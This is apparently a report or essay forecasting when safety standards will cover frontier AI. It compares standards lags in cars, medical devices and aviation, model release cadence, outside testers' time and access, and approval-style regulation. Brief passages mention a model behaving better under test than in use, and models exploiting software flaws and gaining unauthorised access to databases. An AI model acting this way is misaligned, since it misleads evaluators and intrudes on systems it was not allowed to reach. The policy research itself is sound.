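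Progress has been slow. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting with the US aviation regulator, dates that first report to April 2021, more than a year after the original deadline. The joint committee's main standard, ED-324, drew about 1,800 comments in an SAE ballot that closed in April 2025. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. By October, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the group's document list, still had ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. If the committee meets that target, drafting will have taken seven and a half years, more than twice as long as for ISO/PAS 8800.

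The committee has also kept the first edition narrow. It covers only systems that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It excludes cybersecurity, crew interaction with AI, and functions whose failure would have the most severe consequences. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, is deferred to a second edition.

Yet the standards lag in aviation may be very short, because products have had to wait too. In October 2025, AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported that American and European regulators were still certifying PilotEye, a camera system that warns pilots of birds, gliders and other hazards. PilotEye would probably be the first safety-critical product in civil aviation to use machine learning. The committee had therefore started work more than six years before first use. If ED-324 is published on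 its new target date, the lag will be at most about 1.2 years, and it could be negative if the standard is published before the product is in use.

The regulators' own rules are unfinished too. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first proposal for AI rules in November 2025 and took comments until March 2026. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

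### What three fields do to the forecast

For each field, the table shows the time from the first deep-learning product until an international committee first published a document devoted to AI safety in that field. For aviation, the starting point is the first safety-critical machine-learning product.

| Field | First use | Document | Standards lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | October 2015 | ISO/PAS 8800, December 2024 | 9.2 years |
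| Medical devices | November 2016 | ISO/TS 24971-2, June 2026 | 9.6 years |
| Civil aviation | After October 2025 | ED-324, due December 2026 | At most 1.2 years, if on time |

Adding only medical devices to the earlier calculation, with the same assumed factor of two, narrows the 90% range from 2–45 years to about 2–38. The improvement is small because most of the uncertainty is about where frontier AI itself would fall.

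Aviation adds to the uncertainty because it casts doubt on the factor of two. If the aviation lag is 1.2 years, the three values imply that fields typically differ by a factor of more than three. A forecaster who estimated both the typical lag and the spread from these three values alone would get a 90% range of about one month to 260 years. If ED-324 comes out before PilotEye goes on sale, the lognormal model won't work, because it doesn't allow negative lags.

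This favours the view that the automotive lag is no guide by itself, though the three fields together can still inform a forecast. Cars and medical devices had similar lags. In aviation, unlike the other two, regulators held the product back while the committee worked. A forecaster who knew which of these patterns frontier AI would follow could predict its lag much more accurately than the raw range suggests.

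### Where the readings part

The disagreement comes down to a handful of questions about frontier AI:

- Does a standard have to describe the models, or can it describe what developers do? Frequent releases are a serious obstacle only if it has to describe the models.
- Would a government refuse to allow a model's release until there was an agreed way to assess it? Aviation regulators have done roughly that, but the FDA authorised 1,430 AI devices before ISO published its guidance.
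- Who has to agree? A few developers might settle a text among themselves quickly, but ISO's national bodies would still have to vote on it.
- Can a committee write useful requirements for a system with no fixed use? The medical and aviation committees both limited their scope, and a document on frontier models could not leave out general-purpose AI.
- Which documents count? Someone who accepts ISO/IEC 42001 or a company's safety framework may think the wait is already over, while someone who insists on a dedicated International Standard may think it has years to run.

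Someone who thinks cars are no guide doesn't have to answer any of these questions. That position would be hard to defend only if fields with the same answers turned out to have similar lags, and three fields are too few to show that.

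## Whether to count the lag in years or in product generations

A product generation is one vehicle program for cars and one major model release for frontier AI. The nine-year lag for cars covers only two or three generations, while nine years of frontier AI could cover more than 50. Counting from ChatGPT's launch, a frontier standard is due in early 2032 if the lag is a fixed number of years, but it is already overdue if the lag is a fixed number of generations.

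### How long a vehicle program takes

Established carmakers take about four years to develop a new vehicle. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* puts the time from concept to launch at 40 to 50 months or longer, compared with about 24 months at China's new electric-car makers. S&P Global describes the conventional cycle as four to five years.

Some estimates for China are shorter still. Caixin Global's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026) reports that the consulting firm AlixPartners found Chinese manufacturers had cut development to about 20 months by 2025, half the traditional time. Cao's *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control* (2026) gives 18 months for many electric and plug-in hybrid models and at least 36 months for petrol cars. Foreign companies can work this quickly too. Renault developed its electric Twingo in China in 21 months,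 according to NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*.

Vehicle development programs probably can't get much shorter. According to TechSpot, Nissan's finance chief said that moving from digital models to physical production still takes about 12 months and can't be shortened. Chinese regulators are also pushing back because some companies saved time by shortening durability tests. From January 2027 they will require reliability tests before a new vehicle goes on sale, and they have proposed doubling the road testing for electric and plug-in models to 30,000 kilometres.

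Development time and the time between versions of a car are separate measures. Established makers have typically redesigned their cars every five years and their pickups every ten, according to the Institute for Energy Research, an American think tank. This redesign cycle is the better measure to compare with AI, because it corresponds to the interval between releases and AI companies rarely disclose how long a model took to develop. For established carmakers, the two measures are similar enough that the choice between them hardly affects the result.

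### How often AI developers release a major model

The research group Epoch AI lists release dates for the models it scores on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The list includes many small and cheap versions, so counting major releases requires a rule for excluding them. One dataset in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* keeps only the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

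By that rule, OpenAI released nine models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, an average of 58 days apart. The dates up to July 2026 come from Epoch AI's list. TMTPost's *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机* puts the last interval, which began with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at 75 days. OpenAI also released two cheaper models in that interval, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) describes them as part of an effort to lower costs. Counting both would reduce the average to 47 days.

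Anthropic released seven versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and July 2026, an average of 71 days apart. In June 2026 it added a more capable line, Claude Fable, which has reached version 5.2 (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*). Google DeepMind released four Gemini Pro models between February 2025 and February 2026, an average of 126 days apart, and Epoch AI lists no further Pro model by mid-August.

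Version numbers measure progress unreliably because each company decides what to call a new version. GPT-5.1 scored almost the same as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, while GPT-5.2 scored more than three points higher. A stricter count would include only changes in the whole number. OpenAI took 29 months to get from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6. Anthropic also took about 13 months to get from its fourth generation to its fifth. By this count, an AI generation is not much shorter than the fastest Chinese vehicle programs.

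A fair comparison has to follow one company or one product line, because industry-wide counts give much shorter intervals that are misleading here. In *The Release Clock*, a personal newsletter, Segreto counted flagship releases from seven AI developers and found them 14 days apart on average in 2025 and eight days apart in the first half of 2026. The same method would make cars look faster than AI, since companies launched 167 new models in China in 2025, or about one every two days, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese automakers need for speed comes with a price* (2026).

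### Converting the lag

If L is the lag and G is the length of a generation, the lag in generations is L/G. For an established carmaker, with G at 45 months, the midpoint of McKinsey's range:

110 months ÷ 45 months = 2.4 generations

The same 110 months, or 9.2 years, gives very different numbers with other units.

| What counts as one generation | Length | Generations in 9.2 years |
|---|---|---|
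| Development program at an established carmaker | 40–50 months | 2.2–2.8 |
| Redesign cycle at an established carmaker | About 5 years | 1.8 |
| Development program at a new Chinese carmaker | 18–24 months | 4.6–6.1 |
| Whole-number OpenAI model (GPT-5 to GPT-6) | 13 months | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro release | 126 days | 27 |
| Claude Opus release | 71 days | 47 |
| Numbered OpenAI release | 58 days | 57 |

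If the lag is a fixed number of years, frontier AI will go through 57 numbered OpenAI releases before a standard covers it, at the current pace of one every 58 days. If the lag is instead fixed at 2.4 generations, and each numbered release counts as a generation, the wait is less than five months. Counting from ChatGPT, that would have put a standard in April 2023. If only whole-number releases count as generations, at 13 months each, the wait is 2.6 years, which gives a date of mid-2025.

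Both dates have passed without an ISO document specifically on the dangers of frontier models. OpenAI has also released three whole-number generations since ChatGPT's launch (GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-6), so 2.4 generations have passed even if the interval between generations varies.

The car industry gives a reason to doubt that the lag is a fixed number of product generations. ISO/PAS 8800 applies to both Chinese and established makers, and they all got it on the same day. The 9.2-year lag equals 2.4 programs for a company that takes 45 months per program and 4.6 for one that takes 24. If the lag were a fixed number of generations, the faster companies would have had a standard years earlier.

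### Why neither count gives a forecast

Drafting time depends mainly on how committees work. Experts have to write the text, resolve comments and wait for ballots, and the release of a new model does not shorten any of these steps.

ISO spent 39 months drafting ISO/PAS 8800, less time than one program takes at an established carmaker. At the recent pace, the same period would include about 20 numbered OpenAI releases, 17 releases of Claude Opus or nine of Gemini Pro. If only whole-number versions count as generations, the period would still include about three.

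The number of releases in a given drafting period has also been growing. Segreto found that flagship releases across the seven developers averaged 38 days apart in 2023. At that rate, 39 months would include about 31 releases. At the rate for the first half of 2026, the same committee schedule would include about 149.

ISO registered the ISO/PAS 8800 project in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. By the time ISO published the document, OpenAI had also released GPT-4, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview. These releases didn't matter for ISO/PAS 8800, which is about cars, but a committee writing about language models over the same period would have seen its subject change almost completely.

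Capability is a better measure of that change than the number of releases, since a company can split the same progress into more versions. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate it would rise by about 46 points in 39 months, more than the 36-point gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, which were released more than three years apart. If the trend continues, a committee that started today and worked at the speed of the ISO/PAS 8800 group could expect a larger change than the one between those two models before it finished.

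Car models are much less likely than frontier AI models to be replaced while a committee is writing a standard. McKinsey says established manufacturers usually produce variants of a single model for seven to ten years, so a car on sale when a committee starts work will often still be on sale when the standard comes out. Chinese makers are moving away from this pattern. World Auto Forum's *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* reports an AlixPartners finding that Chinese brands' electric and plug-in models on sale in China were 1.6 years old on average, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands' models. A slow committee may therefore increasingly be writing about cars that are no longer on sale.

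Only the drafting time in the nine-year lag gives an approximate minimum for frontier AI, and a committee with a simpler subject or a better first draft could shorten it. Almost six of the nine years passed before ISO opened the project, and no ballot or comment period required that wait.

One can combine the two counts by measuring the time to start in generations and the drafting time in years. The automotive time to start, 5.9 years, is about 1.6 vehicle programs of 45 months each. For AI, 1.6 generations last three months if one counts every numbered release, or 20 months if one counts only whole-number releases. Adding 39 months of drafting gives a lag of about 3½ to 5 years, which would put the standard between mid-2026 and late 2027 if ChatGPT is the starting point.

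This is more plausible than converting the whole lag, but it depends on people starting to write standards after seeing a certain number of product generations, and there is little evidence that they do. Releases may reveal new failures and so create pressure for a standard, but an accident, a new law or a government request could have the same effect without any new release.

### Driving software changes between vehicle programs

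The comparison so far counts in vehicle programs, which may be the wrong unit for the machine learning inside the car, because carmakers now send new software to cars over the internet. The nine-year lag itself starts with such an update, when Tesla sent Autopilot to cars that people already owned.

McKinsey says that Tesla and leading Chinese manufacturers develop software separately from hardware, which lets them fix problems and add features after a car goes on sale. This can shorten the development of a new vehicle by three to ten months, because some of the software can be finished after production begins. According to China Services Info's *Quality and safety stressed as R&D cycle speeding up*, annual product updates have become common in China and can include changes to driver assistance and in-car software.

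If car software had one major update a year, the automotive lag would be about nine software generations, close to the 8.5 whole-number OpenAI generations that would fit into the same period. With an update every three months, it would be about 37, more than the 27 for Gemini Pro. The contrast between two generations of cars and 57 generations of AI models therefore depends on comparing whole vehicles with individual model versions.

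The contrast remains despite this objection. An update has to run on the cameras and computer already in the car, and many updates only fix faults or change the entertainment system. A new language model can also bring abilities that its predecessor lacked, whereas new driving software normally does the same basic job as the old. An update every three months is therefore a generous assumption for cars.

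Regulators can slow the updates too. NDTV reports that China tightened its rules on over-the-air updates in February 2025, making it harder for carmakers to use them to fix problems they should have solved before sale. The Internet Info Agency (2026) says that some manufacturers had put cars on sale without sufficient testing and relied on later updates to correct them.

ISO finished ISO/PAS 8800, though late, while Tesla and others kept changing their software. This weakens one argument for expecting a long lag in frontier AI, that rapid change makes it impossible to finish a standard. A frontier standard written in equally general terms could also remain applicable through many releases, although it might provide little information about what any particular model can do.

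### How long outside testers get

Frequent releases also leave less time for people outside the company to test a model. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI says at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says substantially novel systems often need at least that long.

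Testers usually get less time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has a table of the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors. The testers in the table are METR (a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own), the UK AI Security Institute, and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

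| Model | Release | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the source |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | A week or less |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
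| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

GPT-5 came closest to the recommended period. METR first received a version 20 business days before release, on 10 July 2025, although its evaluation lasted only three weeks. Many companies don't disclose how long testers had, so these models may not be typical. Some earlier projects were longer. OpenAI gave red-teamers access to versions of GPT-4o about two and a half months before its launch, but that project involved many people searching broadly for problems.

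How much time testers have affects what they can find. According to Charnock and colleagues, a tester with one to three weeks can use existing benchmarks and basic prompting to find obvious weaknesses, but usually can't design new methods, build special tools or repeat tests that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK institute had been unable to check whether the model's final safeguards worked.

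Short testing periods may also lengthen the standards lag. A committee can write firmer requirements if it has reliable test methods to cite, and outside testers have little chance to develop those methods during a one-week evaluation. They can still develop them on models already on sale, so this effect may be small.

Twenty business days are about 28 calendar days, or almost half of OpenAI's average interval between numbered releases. GPT-5.2 came 28 days after GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 came 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex. A company could keep up this pace and still give testers the full period by sharing a version of the next model before releasing the current one. But, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the model may change so much during those weeks that the tested version differs from the one customers get.

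Not every release needs the same amount of testing, however. Charnock and colleagues suggest basic access for minor updates and deeper access for much more capable models. AEF-1's recommendation likewise applies only to substantially novel systems. A standard based on this principle would need a way to decide which releases are novel enough, since going by version numbers alone would mean counting GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as equally large steps.

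Testers could also work inside the company continuously. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI, examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Goodfire and Transluce as further participants. At OpenAI's recent pace, four months would cover about two numbered releases, and the testers would not have to start again with each one. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so much that Apollo could not reach a firm conclusion. More time will not help much if the company restricts what testers can examine.

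## Whether an existing approval system shortens the wait

A company that needs a government's approval can't decide alone how much testing is enough or what the testers may see. Approval systems for aircraft and driverless cars seem to have led people to start writing rules early, but not to write them quickly. Approval can also shorten the measured lag by keeping products off the market. Neither the EU nor the United States certifies frontier models before release, so any such effect on frontier AI would depend on a new law.

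### How approval could speed up standards

An approval authority has to approve or reject products, so it needs criteria. When a new technology doesn't fit the existing criteria, the authority's assessors have a reason to ask for new ones, and governments and companies can negotiate them in the committees that maintain the old rules. Delay also costs companies money, since they can't sell a product until the authority has a way to approve it.

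Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, support part of this argument. They define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. They argue that the power to refuse lets regulators shape how firms test. Firms do more testing than they otherwise would, and they have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator because their future products will need approval too.

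They don't discuss how long standards take, so the step from better testing to earlier standards is an inference. They also describe influence in the opposite direction. The FDA's requirements for drugs developed alongside pharmacology and experimental methods, and cancer researchers shaped the agency's view of how to run trials in phases. Requiring a test that nobody knows how to perform won't by itself produce the test.

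### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on common vehicle rules, adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules come in two versions. One, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) as UN Regulation No. 185, is for type approval and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. The other is a global technical regulation that countries with different systems, such as the United States, can build into their own rules.

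UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe the main requirements:

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the driving system's life, and auditors must check it.
- It must present a safety case showing that the system can handle the whole driving task without unreasonable risk.
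- It must test the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that its simulations are credible.
- It must monitor the vehicles in use, report on their performance, and fit a device that records safety data.

The driving system has to do at least as well as a competent human driver. However, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, notes that the rules don't set a single performance figure. An approval authority therefore judges an argument and the evidence for it, not just a test score. This means governments can agree on a procedure for approving AI models without first finding a decisive test.

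The rules took about ten years, counting early work on automated driving in general and on automatic steering. Canada's delegate gave that figure when the UN working party on automated vehicles finished the drafts in January 2026, and Sidley gives it too. The carmakers' international association, OICA, praised the working party for finishing "in a short time", which could also be fair, because delegates spent less than ten years on these particular texts.

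If work began in mid-2016, and first use was Waymo's paid driverless rides in about October 2019, the sum is:

6.7 years of lag = −3.3 years of time to start + 10 years of drafting time

Governments began work on the UN rules before anyone was selling driverless rides, so the time to start is negative. ISO registered its ISO/PAS 8800 project about five years after the UN work began, but published it 18 months before the UN forum voted. The UN rules are law and not a technical standard, so they don't end the standards lag as defined here. But they are the most direct product of the vehicle approval system, and their timing fits the idea that such a system helps with starting work more than with finishing it.

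The early start may have helped ISO as well. When ISO presented its AI project to the UN working party in 2021, regulators there already wanted updates. It is unknown whether that interest made ISO's experts work faster.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) gives governments six months to object or decline to apply it, so late January 2027 is the earliest it is likely to enter into force.

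Work on changes to the rules has already begun. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by 2 October the European Commission had proposed amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. China's delegate said her country's own regulation would add more detailed provisions to the global text. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

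### Driverless services began without type approval

Waymo began selling driverless rides in the United States, where the federal regulator does not approve vehicles before sale. About half a year later, an American organisation published UL 4600, the first standard written for vehicles with no human supervisor. If approval were the main source of demand for standards, we would expect the first one to have come from Europe or Japan, where vehicles need approval before sale.

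American companies still had reasons to want a standard without type approval. A manufacturer that certifies its own vehicles may have to defend that decision in court after a crash, where it can cite a published standard. Driverless companies also had to persuade passengers and cities to accept their cars. UL 4600 is based on a safety case, as the UN rules are, so the lack of type approval did not lead to a very different kind of document.

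Countries without type approval can also benefit from a forum that exists mainly because other countries have it. For example, the American delegate told the working party that her government was proud of the work and intended to publish the draft for public comment. Australia takes part in the UN agreement on vehicle approval but issues no type approvals itself. A frontier AI standard written for one government's approval system might spread to other countries in the same way.

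Medical devices are harder to reconcile with the mechanism. The FDA has authorised AI devices since 1995, but the lag to a dedicated ISO document was 9.6 years, slightly longer than for cars. This is probably because the FDA could assess each device on its own evidence without waiting for an agreed standard. Approval creates strong demand for a standard only if the authority won't decide without one.

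### Earlier standards or later products

Approval can shorten the lag by changing either the date of the standard or the date of first use:

reduction in lag = years by which the standard comes sooner + years by which the product comes later

Suppose that, without an approval system, a product would go on sale in 2022 and a standard would follow in 2030. With one, the authority keeps the product off the market until 2028 and the standard follows in 2029. The lag falls from eight years to one, but only one of the seven years saved comes from a faster standard, and the other six come from the delayed sale.

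A regulator who wants to protect the public may be equally satisfied with either outcome, but someone forecasting when a standard will exist should count only the years by which it comes sooner.

The lag in aviation seems to be short mainly because products enter service later. The committee started early but has written slowly, and regulators did not let the PilotEye camera system into service in the meantime.

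For cars, it is harder to tell how much approval delayed deployment. Driverless services started in the United States, which has no type approval, but Waymo and many of its rivals were also based there. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, initially for small production runs, so the UN rules were not the only route to approval there. UN News notes that the widespread automated driving people predicted a decade ago failed to materialise. The technology was late, so approval can't explain all of the delay outside the United States.

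### The EU's AI law ran ahead of its standards

The EU's AI Act is a closer parallel to frontier AI because it regulated products that companies were already selling. Its strictest product rules cover high-risk uses, such as software for screening job applicants and AI in medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it complies with the Act. Carpenter and Ezell distinguish this requirement from approval regulation. For many uses, the provider does the assessment itself, much as an American carmaker does.

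The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write harmonised standards for these systems in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law. The committees missed the August 2025 deadline.

The high-risk duties were to start in August 2026 for most uses and in August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In June 2026, the EU postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to August 2028.

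The law created demand, since the Commission requested the standards before legislators had agreed on the final text. But the timetable was optimistic, allowing 27 months for a whole set of standards when ISO needed 39 for ISO/PAS 8800 alone.

The EU postponed the duties when the standards were late. It could have enforced them anyway, because harmonised standards are an optional route to compliance. But companies would then have had to work out for themselves what the Act's general wording required, and some might have withdrawn products that customers already relied on. Aviation regulators had an easier decision with PilotEye, because no airline or pilot depended on it yet.

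A postponement can weaken the incentive the law was supposed to create. Some experts on standards committees work for companies that the duties will cover, and those companies have less reason to hurry if a late standard delays the duties. There is no evidence here that anyone stalled deliberately, and the difficulty of the subject is enough to explain the delay.

Even so, the AI Act probably made work on these standards start sooner, because the Commission would otherwise have had little reason to request them. But the case shows that a legal deadline is poor evidence of when a standard will be finished. The EU avoided this problem for general-purpose models, where providers' duties began in August 2025, by relying on a code of practice until standards are ready.

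### What binds frontier developers now

The EU's AI Act puts general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations in its top tier, and the EU's AI Office can add models below that threshold. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws, developers of top-tier models must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Act lets developers do the evaluations themselves, but the code of practice expects signatories to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already considered safe or the company can't find suitable experts.

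California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another American think tank, says all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer must publish how it manages catastrophic risks. California and Illinois normally give it 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, while New York's usual limit is 72 hours. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027.

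Outside evaluation has been the most contested requirement. New York's bill originally made it compulsory, and California's legislators added it to theirs in July 2025. Both states dropped it from the final text amid industry opposition, and their laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement, but developers there do not need a state official's approval to release a model.

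| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Outside evaluation | Government approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Optional in the Act, expected under the code of practice | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used any | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Optional, with the same disclosure | No |
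| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Required | No |
| Federal testing agreements | Voluntary | Government testers get early access | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Independent audits | None in the sponsors' summary |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Unpublished | Under dispute | The government could block some releases |

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), explains the reasoning behind the California law. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check what they say. According to the report, legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. California responds by collecting evidence that can inform later laws. AEI likewise calls required transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

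Laws of this kind create less demand for a standard than an approval requirement would. A developer can comply by publishing and following its own framework, so no product has to wait for a committee to agree on a text. These laws may still help a future committee by providing incident reports and descriptions of what companies actually do.

The federal government has come closer to reviewing models before release, but only with developers' agreement. CSIS reports that the White House briefly considered some form of government review after Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026, because the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The executive order that followed in June made it voluntary for developers to give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, now has agreements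 with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

The government can also restrict a model without an approval system or a safety standard. On 12 June, it used export controls to block people who aren't US citizens from using Mythos and Anthropic's Fable. If governments can act case by case in an emergency, they may feel less urgency to agree on general criteria.

### What Congress has considered

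Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size.

Senate negotiators discussed a system closer to approval. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that they were debating whether to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could stop the release of certain models it judged unsafe under the proposal, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who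 should run the safety tests and had not published any text.

A power to block releases is weaker than type approval. A carmaker in Europe can't sell a new type of vehicle until an authority approves it, whereas under the Senate draft as reported, a developer could apparently release a model unless the government blocked it. Releases would go ahead without a standard, so developers would have little reason to press for one. The government might still want one, because it would have to defend its decisions in court and agreed criteria would strengthen its case.

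Bipartisan Senate talks on AI safety had stopped by the end of September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted a vote on their own bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. But *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Speaker of the House did not plan to act before the election and that President Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December.

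In a joint letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and others asked for a law that goes further, with binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. Such a law could pass before its standards were written, as the AI Act did. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, and a committee began at once and took the same 39 months as ISO/PAS 8800, the standard would appear in about September 2030. That is just under eight years after ChatGPT's launch, only a little less than the automotive lag. This assumes that nobody starts before the law passes, which may be too pessimistic.

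### Why approval fits frontier AI poorly

Carpenter and Ezell argued in 2024 that drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI didn't meet. The first difficulty they raised was deciding what to approve. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and every patient who takes it adds to the evidence about the same product. But a developer or customer can retrain an AI model on new data or connect it to new tools, which may change its risks. The regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product, and test results for one version might not apply to the next.

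The number of models a law covers depends heavily on its threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates in May 2026, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws, and about 15 more between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The EU's top tier, which starts at 10²⁵, would therefore have included about 18 models, six times as many. Neither threshold directly measures how dangerous a model is.

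AI can also become dangerous before a regulator has a finished product to approve. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal a model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether large training runs, or even the operation of large data centres, should require a regulator's approval. Korzekwa similarly objects that a check at the point of sale comes too late.

Testing is a bigger obstacle, because nobody knows the probabilities of the worst outcomes from frontier AI, and some may be outcomes that nobody has thought of. Drug regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to estimate how often each occurs. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that supervisors ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, and red-teamers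 may likewise test only for disasters they can imagine. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

Even good tests need someone to check that companies carry them out. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and AI developers face nothing comparable. Drug regulation itself has gaps after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run follow-up studies.

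Enforcement would be difficult if a developer trained a model secretly or moved to a country with weaker rules. However, training a frontier model requires so much computing power that data-centre operators might notice. A few large developers would also be easier to supervise than many small ones, although cheaper training methods could bring in more developers.

Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as the most serious problems. The UN driving rules partly address the second, because they combine a safety case with monitoring after sale instead of relying on a decisive test. But a road regulator can learn from many ordinary journeys and minor collisions, while a regulator trying to prevent an AI-assisted biological attack has no such record.

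### Where approval could work

Carpenter and Ezell still think approval is possible, but they expect any workable system to develop gradually, as drug approval did. The American drug law of 1906 let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale followed roughly 30 years later, in the 1930s, after crises and advances in pharmacology. Congress did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962, 56 years after the original law.

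Existing reporting duties might be AI's equivalent of the 1906 law. Regulators could learn from incident reports which harms to look for, and evaluators could turn their separate methods into common tests. Approval would be most plausible where a few identifiable companies build the models, outsiders can see large training runs, and reliable tests exist for the risk in question. It might therefore begin with particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, before anyone tried to certify a model as safe overall. This order is an inference, since Carpenter and Ezell don't propose one.

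Some of the conditions have improved since they wrote. California now requires incident reports, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring them, and government testers get early access to models from five leading companies. Singer and colleagues also note that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These incidents are worrying, but they give regulators actual events to study, at least for cyber risks.

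If Carpenter and Ezell are right, an approval system for frontier AI is more likely to follow the first useful standards than to produce them. Their drug example may exaggerate the wait, since evaluators can run thousands of tests on a model in the time it takes to recruit patients for one clinical trial. But Carpenter and Ezell also warn that the worst harms could happen before regulators have learned enough, and that recovery might then be difficult. They therefore accept that catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

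## Whether having few developers makes agreement faster

Fewer companies build frontier models than build cars, which is one reason to expect a shorter standards lag for frontier AI. But economists' models of standards committees, and data on internet standards, suggest that agreement depends more on what each company stands to lose than on how many companies there are. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body, which may soon test this.

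### How many companies are on each side

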